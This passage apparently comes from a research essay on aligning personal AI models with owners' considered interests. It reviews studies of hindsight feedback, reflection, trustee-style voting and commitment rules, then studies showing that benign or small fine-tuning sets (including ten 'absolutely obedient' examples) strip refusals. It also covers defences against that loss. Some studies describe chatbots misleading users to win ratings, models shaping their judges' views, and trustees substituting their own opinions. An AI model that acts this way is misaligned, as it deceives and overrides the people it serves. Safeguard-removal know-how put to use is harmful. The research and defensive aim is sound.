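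Any such method also needs a test for excessive disagreement. The 0.6% that Blank and colleagues achieved by swapping labels covers only cases where the model was right to begin with. A model that never changed its mind would score even better, but it would infuriate a user who had found a real mistake.

The penalty also depends on knowing which beliefs are false. A bank statement can show whether the bettor is ahead for the year, so a trainer could penalise a model for wrongly agreeing that they are. No record shows whether the bettor's brother was being unfair. Someone has to judge that, and if the owner does, the reward again reflects the owner's view of who was right.

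## Training on what the owner endorses after reflection

Even if the owner has to be the judge, a trainer can choose when and how to ask them. Suppose an untuned model finds the odds at once in 30% of cases and otherwise mentions the bettor's losses first. The bettor prefers the quick answer 80% of the time on match nights, but only 30% of the time on Sundays, with a bank statement open. Under the formula for training on choices, with β at 3, training on the match-night choices raises the share of quick answers to 96%, while training the same way on the same bettor's Sunday choices lowers it to 3%.

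Several procedures aim for something closer to the Sunday verdict.

| Procedure | Input | Output | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late judgement | An answer and its consequences, real or simulated | A rating made in hindsight | Luck, delay and consequences nobody sees |
| Guided reflection | Examples, questions and the owner's replies | An account of what the owner values | The questions can change the account |
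| A trustee's estimate | A profile of the owner and a choice to make | Scores for short-term and long-term benefit | The model supplies the scores |
| Endorsement by the later self | A whole course of events | One verdict on all of it | The model may have shaped the judge |
| A rule set in advance | An instruction given on a calm day | A limit on later requests | The calm day may be misleading too |

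### The adviser who knows everything

Philosophers have long debated the ideal behind these procedures. Full-information theories hold that a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Henry Sidgwick discussed such a view in the nineteenth century, and Richard Brandt later asked which desires a person would keep after repeated, vivid exposure to the facts.

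Peter Railton proposes in "Moral Realism" (1986) that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. His example is a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising they are dehydrated. The traveller's informed self would want them to want clear fluids instead.

A bettor who knew everything would know tonight's score and would bet the rent on it, which would be a bad choice for the actual bettor. Making the informed self an adviser avoids this problem, because an adviser has to consider what is best for someone who doesn't know the score, has lost money all season and will be tempted to bet again on Saturday.

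Connie Rosati objected in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that such an adviser may be impossible. To compare the lives open to a person, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and that depends on the character of the person living it. Nobody can adopt all those points of view at once, and some experiences change people so much that they can no longer appreciate what they used to enjoy. Rosati also argued that if all this information would turn the bettor into a very different person, it isn't obvious why the actual bettor should care what that person thinks.

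These objections get stronger the further the imagined self is from the real one. It is much easier to say what the bettor would want after seeing that they had lost £900 since August than to say how they would compare a life with betting to a life without it, if they have bet every week since they were eighteen. A trainer therefore does better to correct particular mistakes than to try to compute the wishes of an all-knowing owner. This is much less ambitious than Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" of 2004, which *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes as aligning AI with the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to deliberate.

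### Judging an answer by what followed

One way to correct a mistake is to wait until its consequences are known. A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and a model can raise those expectations without improving anything. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this as two averages of the same quantity, U, which adds up how well things go for the user after the conversation:

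foresight value = average of U, given what the user believes about the world

hindsight value = average of U, given what a separate simulation predicts

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution. The foresight value rises because the shopper now expects a better television. The hindsight value doesn't rise, because the simulation doesn't use the conversation as input, so the false claim can't affect it. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the reason to mislead, because the chatbot can't influence its errors.

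In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the model and makes a decision. A second model then simulates what the decision leads to, and a judge compares two conversations in light of their simulated outcomes. Training adjusts the model to favour the conversation the judge preferred. Liang and colleagues used a large Llama model as the simulated user, the simulator and the judge. They fine-tuned smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons each for advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

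True utility in the shop was −1 for buying something that failed the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When the judge rated conversations immediately, satisfaction climbed during training while true utility fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Both measures rose when the judge rated with hindsight instead.

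The researchers next tested two of the trained models with 200 people. Each participant asked a chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
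| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two models almost equally before they knew the outcome. An owner who rates answers immediately would have had no reason to prefer the better model.

This is the best experimental evidence for late judgement, but it concerns an easy kind of regret. The researchers assigned each requirement, such as 8K resolution, so the study measured whether people got what they had been told to want, not whether those requirements were worth wanting. The training feedback also came from a simulated judge, and all the participants rated models trained to serve shoppers in general.

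Betting adds another difficulty, because the outcome of one bet is mostly luck. If the bettor wins 47.5% of their even-money bets, then nearly half of the time they will be pleased with a bad decision in hindsight. Over 80 such bets of £10, they lose £40 on average, but they still have about a 29% chance of finishing ahead. A simulation has an advantage over real hindsight here, because it can show the bettor a thousand seasons instead of one. It can show how much money they would win or lose, but any value it gave to the evenings with the brother would be a guess.

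A model can still learn from real consequences when its owner can't or won't rate its answers. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its user's feedback, advises trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. It also suggests learning from later actions, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, because people are often too polite to complain. But later actions would be a poor guide to the interests of the bettor, who goes back to the betting site even after evenings they regret.

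A shorter form of hindsight uses only the user's next message. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer and complains. The model then recomputes how probable each word of its answer is with the complaint in its input, and training discourages the words that have become less probable. This should work well when the model has ignored an instruction. But on a match night the bettor is likely to reply "thanks", which wouldn't reveal any later regret.

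### Reflecting before giving a verdict

An owner can also think before judging, which avoids the wait. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that guides this thinking. In the main study, 21 people watched an agent pick apples and collect rubbish in a small grid of orchards, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully.

The system sorted examples of the agent's behaviour into groups and showed each person one typical example from each. The person said whether it was respectful and why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others they might consider, and the person replied. If this changed their mind, they could go back to the examples. Finally, the system asked about the case it found hardest, using

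uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

which is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and close to 0 when one answer is nearly certain. The language model then judged new cases with the whole conversation in its input. No weights changed, though a trainer could use such judgements as rewards for changing them.

The system matched people's own labels with 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. Guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the system scored 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. A small neural network scored 79% on those dilemmas, but it was trained on 30 labels from each person, while the dialogue used only six examples. Guided reflection therefore looks most useful for an owner who will answer a few questions but won't label dozens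 of cases.

Some people changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit, and they may well be right, since few people have a settled view on how an apple-picking agent ought to behave. But the participants labelled the test cases straight after the dialogue, so part of the gain may have come from the dialogue moving them towards features that the system had suggested and could therefore recognise. Asking the same people again a month later would help to show how much of the gain came from this.

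The bettor faces the same risk if the model asks on a Sunday, "Is it really about seeing your brother?" The question may help them notice something true, or it may suggest a flattering explanation. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes an idea for a similar tool, a Socratic coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help. An owner could make such a coach safer by writing their own answer before seeing any suggestions, and keeping both that answer and any revised one.

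### Delegates and trustees

A model can't hold a Socratic dialogue with its owner before every request, so it will often have to estimate the owner's interests on its own. In the terms of political theory, that makes it a trustee instead of a delegate. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them.

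Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles in simulated votes on American policy. They had GPT-4o write 100 profiles of fictional voters, and then had four models vote on each voter's behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good a yes and a no would be for that person, and the researchers combined the scores. In the simpler version, each option's total is

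U = w × u_short + (1 − w) × u_long

where w is the weight on the short term. The other version uses scores for six successive five-year periods:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

With α near 1, the last five years count almost as much as the first. With α near 0, only the first five count.

In the betting case, suppose a model gives finding the odds a score of 80 for tonight and 20 for the long term, and gives refusing 30 and 60. Finding the odds scores higher overall if w, the weight on tonight, is above 0.44, and refusing scores higher if w is below that. The formula doesn't determine w, and the four scores are the model's own estimates.

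Giving more weight to the long term moved votes towards the models' own opinions, which the researchers measured by asking each model to vote without a profile. On contested policies, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own opinion 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a long-term trustee. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On raising the minimum wage, however, Claude Sonnet's trustee votes moved further from its own view.

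On topics where experts largely agree, trustee votes usually moved towards the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But GPT-4o mini's votes moved away from the experts' views on average, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on the wording.

The experiment can't establish that trustees are wise about facts and biased about values, because every model's own opinion already matched the experts on all the consensus topics. Any move towards the experts was therefore also a move towards the model's own opinion. Separating the two would require topics on which a model disagrees with the experts, to see whether its trustee votes move towards their view or its own.

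The shift also varied by group. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the models' opinions 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees, while for Democrats the figure fell from 92% to 86%. Profiles with incomes below $50,000 shifted by 22 points, and those above $100,000 by 5. An owner whose views differ from the base model's therefore has more to lose from a trustee, and training on a trustee's scores would put the base model's opinions into the owner's model.

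These models are old, the roles came from prompts, and no real voters judged whether the trustee had served them. The result is still a good reason to use each role for different questions. A model can act as a trustee, using its own judgment, about the bookmaker's margin, which it can probably estimate better than the bettor can. It can act as a delegate, deferring to the bettor, about how much an evening with a brother is worth. Many questions involve both, but the model can at least separate the two parts when it explains its advice.

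### Approval by a later self

A verdict on one answer can miss what matters about a whole season. The bettor might forgive any single bet and still regret forty of them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a condition on the whole course of events:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, including the state of the world, what the person believed and wanted, and what the AI did. θ_T is what the person wants at the end. D_refl measures how dissatisfied they are when they look back, and is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The condition requires D_refl to stay below a tolerance, ε_refl.

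At the end of the season, the bettor might say they would have dropped the midweek bets and kept the cup final. Training on that judgment can reward answers that annoyed them at the time. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D_refl, which parts of the past count as changeable, and how to weigh the person's conflicting wishes.

Even a perfect measurement would be hard to train on. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem. From one verdict in May, a trainer can't tell which of three hundred answers since August deserved it, whereas a thumbs-up arrives within seconds and refers to a particular answer. They suggest using established psychological questionnaires to measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. Monthly questions would give a trainer more data than one verdict a year, though still far less than ratings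 do.

A deeper problem is that the model helps shape the views of the person who will judge it. Suppose one model helps the bettor cut back, and in May the bettor rates the season 7 out of 10. Another model persuades the bettor that losing is part of the fun, and the bettor rates the season 9. A trainer who looks only at the final ratings will choose the second model, and the bettor will agree with that choice.

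An owner's approval can become less reliable even without any persuasion by the model. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who were more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. An owner who lets a model handle their money for a year may similarly become less able to tell whether it is handling the money well. Their approval at the end of the year would then be sincere but poorly informed.

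Kanwal and Tran respond with a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the model with those under a baseline, such as having no model, and call the distance at each time Δ(t). They cap Δ(t) at every step and also cap its sum over the whole period. They describe the cap at each step as a limit on speed, but Δ(t) as they define it is the whole gap built up by time t, so the cap limits how far the person can move from the baseline. This is arguably better, because a gap that grows by 0.01 a week would always satisfy a speed limit of 0.02 a week, yet would reach 0.52 after a year. Gwern accepts drift in a Guardian Angel's values if it is slow and subtle enough not to matter much within a lifetime, though this is also the kind of drift an owner is least likely to notice.

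Choosing the baseline is harder. Without a model, the bettor might keep betting, and a strict cap would then forbid a model from helping them stop. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. They also discuss a cautious rule by Carroll and colleagues, which selects only policies at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. In the betting case, finding the odds is worse than doing nothing by the bettor's Sunday standard, and blocking the sites is worse by their Wednesday standard, so the rule recommends doing nothing. Somebody has to decide which changes in the owner count as improvements, because measuring the owner's preferences cannot settle the question.

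### Whose judgement should prevail

Gwern thinks a personal model should be guided by its owner's values, under a rule against outside steering that the proposal calls mental sovereignty. Gwern accepts that developers' written principles may be appropriate in widely deployed systems, but thinks the owner should be free from their pressure "inside the privacy" of a personal model.

This is a strong argument against a trustee that brings in its developer's politics, but a weaker one against all pushback. Gwern also wants the model to help its owner develop their ideals and not "settle for mediocrity and stasis", and an owner who wants that help has to accept some discomfort. The two principles are compatible only if the ideals are the owner's and the model can point to where the owner expressed them.

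Anderson and colleagues reach a similar position. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. The user would pick a role for the model: a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. The coach would have to give reasons, and the user could always overrule it. This mostly answers the charge of paternalism, because an adult who chooses a coach has agreed to hear things they won't like.

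Developers' rules also combine concern for users with respect for their decisions. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and accepts forms of reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. When a lawful activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to note briefly when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once they have understood the concern.

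The standards differ a little. Anthropic's refers to flourishing, which people can be wrong about, so it leaves more room for a trustee's judgement than OpenAI's, which refers to the user's own goals. On a match night, a model following either document would probably remind the bettor of what they said on Sunday and then find the odds if they insisted.

### A rule the bettor makes on Sunday

A reminder may not be enough for someone who knows they will ignore it. Homer's Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens, and ordered them not to untie him even if he begged. The bettor could similarly write on Sunday: "From noon on match days, don't find odds or open betting sites for me. The cup final is an exception, up to £10. Any change to this rule takes effect after 48 hours."

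A model that follows this rule is acting as a delegate, not a trustee, when it refuses the bettor's direct request on Wednesday, because the bettor told it earlier to do so at this moment. Following that instruction satisfies mental sovereignty better than acting on the model's own estimate of the bettor's welfare would. Kanwal and Tran likewise mention commitment mechanisms as a way to align people's choices with their longer-term commitments.

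The rule conflicts with the owner's right to overrule the model at any time, and the 48-hour delay is a compromise. The bettor can still change anything, but not in time to bet on tonight's match. A delay that suits betting would be dangerous if, for instance, a rule against spending savings blocked an emergency payment, so each rule should be as narrow as possible.

Sunday's judgement also needs checking, in case shame led the bettor to ban betting on the cup final too. They could wait to put the rule fully into effect until they confirm it a week later, preferably after a win. At the end of the season, they could review the rule using their bank statement and a note of which evenings they enjoyed, and loosen it if they want to. If they confirm the rule several times in different moods, that is much better evidence of their considered interests than any single verdict.

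The training also has to be consistent with the rule, or a rating the bettor gives in anger on Wednesday will weaken the refusal. The trainer could hold back all match-day ratings for two days, then show the bettor each exchange again and train only on the ratings they confirm. This would leave fewer ratings, but the opening example suggests that the ones removed could do the most damage.

Even then, a model is a weak restraint. The bettor could argue with it, open the betting site in another window or, if they run the model at home, switch to an older copy at ten to eight. An ordinary program that blocks the sites at set times is harder to argue with than a model trained to refuse. Someone who would switch that off too could sign up to Britain's GAMSTOP scheme, which bars people from licensed online gambling sites for at least six months and doesn't let them cancel early. The model may be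 most useful if it helps the bettor fill in the form on Sunday.

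## How fine-tuning weakens the safety training a model came with

A rule against match-day betting works only if the model will refuse its owner, and refusal is one of the behaviors that fine-tuning weakens most easily. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the developer's safety training, so an owner who only wants better emails can end up with a model that is more likely to help forge a prescription.

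### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning weakened the safety training of two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used three kinds of training data. The first paired openly harmful requests with answers that complied. The second had only ten examples, none of them harmful, which taught the model to see itself as an absolutely obedient agent. The third was ordinary public data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

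The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The requests covered 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
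| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure to 88.8% for less than $0.20, which mainly matters for deliberate misuse. The Alpaca and Dolly results matter more to a well-meaning owner, because nothing in that data was meant to weaken refusals, yet training on it still did, though much less than training on harmful examples.

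### What later work confirmed and qualified

The effect also appears in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. A Llama model first trained on 10,000 additional safety examples went from 0% to 59.6%.

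With a LoRA add-on, however, the same 100 examples left Llama at 2.4%, lower than before fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure was 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen.

Full fine-tuning damaged Llama's general abilities as well as its safety. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. An owner would probably discard that model. With LoRA, the scores were 68.2% and 65.3%, so the LoRA results are a better guide to what happens to models people would keep using. They suggest little loss of safety from a hundred examples and possibly a large loss from thousands.

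The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on both the base model and the task. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two models trained to summarise chat conversations. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while that of Google's Gemma rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training Llama-2 on school mathematics instead raised its rate to just 3.3%.

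Models that take speech as input have the same weakness. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained three of them on harmless recordings. Randomly chosen recordings usually made the models comply with more harmful requests, but the effect was erratic. Kimi-Audio's compliance rate went from 4.6% to 5.4%, 2.9% or 32.7%, depending on how much of the dataset the researchers used. When they instead picked the harmless recordings that most resembled harmful requests, Kimi-Audio's rate reached 87.1%. Resemblance in meaning mattered most for Kimi-Audio, but for Qwen2.5-Omni, resemblance in sound did more damage than resemblance in meaning. An owner who trains a model on voice notes couldn't find the risk from similar sound by reading the transcripts.

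Some of the reported safety losses may come from the tests themselves. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA add-ons for four small models on harmless tasks. Safety usually got worse during the first two passes through the data and then improved. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights gave harmful replies to 8.5% of test requests, down from 27.0% before training.

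After training on multiple-choice science questions, the same model answered nearly everything with a single letter. The automated judge often marked the letter as unsafe, even though it gave no help with a harmful request, so the model seemed to get much worse, at 48.7%. The choice of benchmark could also reverse the result. After mathematics training, a Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

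*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) adds that earlier studies disagree about whether longer training weakens safety further, and that researchers usually run each experiment once, with fixed settings. The evidence that harmless tuning can weaken refusals is strong, but the size of the drop in any one study is a much less reliable guide to how a particular owner's model will change.

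### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The chance of a harmful reply is roughly

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Suppose that before safety training these two chances are 0.9 and 0.8, so their product is 0.72. If safety training cut the first, the chance of a compliant opening, to 0.01 and left the second unchanged, the product would drop to 0.008. The model would look safe, but anything that raised the first chance to 0.3 would bring the product back up to 0.24.

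Qi and colleagues found good evidence in a 2024 paper that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2's chat version began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Fine-tuning the chat version on harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones, and six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Ordinary training examples probably also make a compliant opening more likely, since they nearly always start by answering the question.

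Another explanation concerns the direction in which training moves the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another towards safe ones, and recorded which way each copy's weights moved. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured its movement along each direction at every step t:

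p(t) = (θ_t − θ₀) · V

During fine-tuning, the model's weights moved steadily further from their starting values in the harmful direction, but barely moved in the safe direction. As the distance moved in the harmful direction rose from 0 to 6, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the drift had slowed.

This is worrying for an owner who keeps training a model. Each month's update may be small, but drift in the same direction adds up, and a model that still passes its tests may not yet have reached the point where its refusals collapse.

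Harmless and harmful examples probably push the weights in partly the same direction because both teach the model to do as it is asked. Picking examples that overlap less with harmful training reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, full fine-tuning raised Llama's harmful compliance to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A different way of choosing them gave 66.7%.

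Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning damages how a model routes a request. On their account, the earlier layers represent a request as harmful, and the last layers turn that into a refusal. They found that after tuning, the signal for refusing still built up through the layers, but the signal for complying appeared earlier and grew larger. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence for their account, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, and copying it would restore the refusal under nearly any theory.

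The speed of recovery is better evidence that fine-tuning does not erase safety behaviour. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example runs. So few examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes that fine-tuning only displaces the behaviour. In the audio models, the component that processes sound stayed fixed during training. Roh and colleagues found that these models could still detect harmful content after they had stopped refusing it.

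These explanations are compatible. The last layers determine a response's opening words, and drifting weights could change those words while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact.

### Learning to comply instead of refusing

To find which harmless examples weaken a model's safety training, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at what each example trains the model to stop doing. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. If the training data supplies a helpful answer to one of these, the model learns to comply where it used to refuse, and it may start complying with harmful requests too.

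The researchers tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two harmless datasets that it initially refused at similar rates (91% and 94%). The model complied with 69% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, but only 5% after training on the second.

They attribute the difference to a shortcut in the second dataset. The model could fit the answers by relying on a superficial feature of the training requests, so it learned a narrow exception and kept its general tendency to refuse. The first dataset had no such shortcut, and the model became less likely to refuse requests of any kind. The damage seems to require both the lack of a shortcut and requests that the model would usually refuse, because a dataset of requests it seldom refused did little damage even without a shortcut.

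Wang and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, with a single random seed. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points, but the exact figures could change in a second run. They also counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the replies in the 69% may not have helped a criminal.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same model on four sets of 100 harmless requests with identical answers, and an AI judge scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in these sets. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. This experiment also used one seed, but the steady rise supports the idea that replacing more refusals does more damage.

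Ordinary harmless data weakened the safety training comparatively little. The model scored 1.13 on the same test after training on unaltered Alpaca examples, against 4.64 after training on openly harmful ones. This is reassuring for most owners, whose emails contain few requests that a model would refuse.

The exceptions are people whose legitimate work sounds alarming. A nurse may ask about fatal doses, and a crime novelist about poisons. If they train the model on the answers they wanted when it refused, they are training in the kind of change that Wang and colleagues studied. They can at least identify those examples beforehand by checking which training requests the original model refuses.

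### How much is careless training?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly dataset with the usual settings, it answered 16.0% of harmful requests without using a refusal phrase. Better settings reduced this to 4.6%, with no loss of quality on a general test of following instructions.

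The settings that mattered control how abruptly the weights change. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the batch size sets how many examples the training software averages for each update. Small updates based on many examples preserved refusals best. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights and found that refusals disappeared while the model's other abilities declined only slowly. Abrupt updates can therefore destroy refusals in a training run that otherwise looks successful.

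The training settings probably explain part of the result from 100 Alpaca examples. For full fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues used batches of only 20 examples and a learning rate at the top of the range that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that higher learning rates and smaller batches usually made the damage to safety training worse.

But good settings don't solve the problem for every model. With the best settings Kim and colleagues found, a small Qwen model still answered 13.3% of harmful requests and Microsoft's Phi-3 answered 18.3%. The well-tuned Llama also gave harmful answers to 48.9% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get round refusals, though it may have had some of that weakness before tuning.

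The training data also matters. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Orca, a different public collection, the Llama model answered none of the harmful requests. So the claim that careful training largely avoids the loss is convincing for Llama-2 but only partly convincing for other models. An owner who copies settings from an online guide has little reason to assume that whoever chose them considered their effect on refusals.

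### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into the fine-tuning data. In the 2023 experiments, adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) explains theoretically when such mixing helps, and proves that safety data can reduce the loss of safety even when it is only a stand-in for the data the developer used.

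Kim and colleagues had more success with this approach, which cut Llama-2's rate on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.8% with a small drop in quality. A stricter method, which blocks updates that conflict with stored safety examples, cut it to 0.6%. But that model gave good answers to only 68% of complicated harmless prompts, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning, and an owner might reasonably think the added safety doesn't justify that loss.

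Adding safety examples after tuning seems to require little data, since Guo and colleagues needed only ten to fifty examples. Most knowledge scores barely changed, although one fell by 10.6 points. But the tests were multiple-choice and yes-or-no, so they probably wouldn't detect whether a model had started refusing innocent questions about medicines.

Other defences limit how far the model can change. LoRA already does this to some extent. The owner can also weaken an add-on after training. Using W + ½BA instead of W + BA, for example, puts the model's weights halfway between the original and the tuned version. Kim and colleagues found that blending the original weights back in reduced harmful answers while general performance stayed fairly steady, though the owner would presumably also lose some of the personal style.

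SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after the developer's alignment training, then corrects parts of the add-on that stray too far from that difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that its results varied widely. On mathematics, SafeLoRA cut an 8-billion-weight Llama model's harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered its accuracy by less than one point. On science questions, the most accurate version of SafeLoRA was four points less accurate than plain LoRA and gave more harmful replies (6.7% compared with 3.6%). An owner therefore has to test a defence on their own model before relying on it.

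It is also possible to protect only the opening words. The method in the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues multiplies the training signal for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the original, and β sets the strictness. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. If training has tripled a token's probability, w falls to 0.2 with β at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens. With β at 0.1, the value for tokens after the fifth, it is still 0.95. The model can thus keep learning the body of an answer after it has almost stopped changing how answers begin.

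For chat summaries, this method reduced Llama-2's rate of harmful responses from 23.4% to 3.2%, while the quality score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. The tradeoff was worse for mathematics, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4% and the loss of safety being prevented was already small. The method also restricts changes to how responses open, which many owners want to change because a greeting or a blunt first sentence is part of a person's style.

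Screening the training data is hard because dangerous examples may contain nothing objectionable. Wang and colleagues' *Safety Offset Learning* describes a harmless-looking dataset that substantially weakened refusals. A standard content filter flagged none of it but 0.6% of the ordinary Alpaca data that did little damage.

A better screen would measure how each example changes the model's weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* calculates the update that one example would cause, then subtracts its movement in the safe direction from its movement in the harmful direction. A high score marks an example to leave out. But finding the two directions requires first training a harmful copy and a safe copy of the model, which is a lot of work for an amateur fine-tuning on a folder of emails.

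Roh and colleagues report that training audio models on the recordings least like harmful requests kept their compliance with such requests near zero, as did putting a written safety instruction in the model's input. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying on text models too. Leaving out examples could make a personal model less useful, because the messages closest to dangerous subjects may be those about illness, debt or a violent relative. Without them, the model would have the least information about its owner where understanding matters most.

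### Whose protection is lost

An owner who never asks for malware loses little when the model stops refusing to write it, because that refusal protected other people. The safeguards that protect the owner often take a different form, such as a warning or a question, and the benchmarks behind most of these results don't measure those.

| What the model should do | Whom it mainly protects | Does a refusal benchmark test it? |
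| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to write malware or plan a break-in | Other people | Yes |
| Refuse to help defraud someone | Other people | Yes |
| Refuse to describe methods of self-harm | The owner | Only if it includes such requests |
| Respond with care when the owner sounds desperate | The owner | No |
| Warn that a message from "the bank" looks like a scam | The owner | No |
| Say that a symptom needs a doctor today | The owner | No |
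| Point out the risks of a loan before helping to get it | The owner | No |

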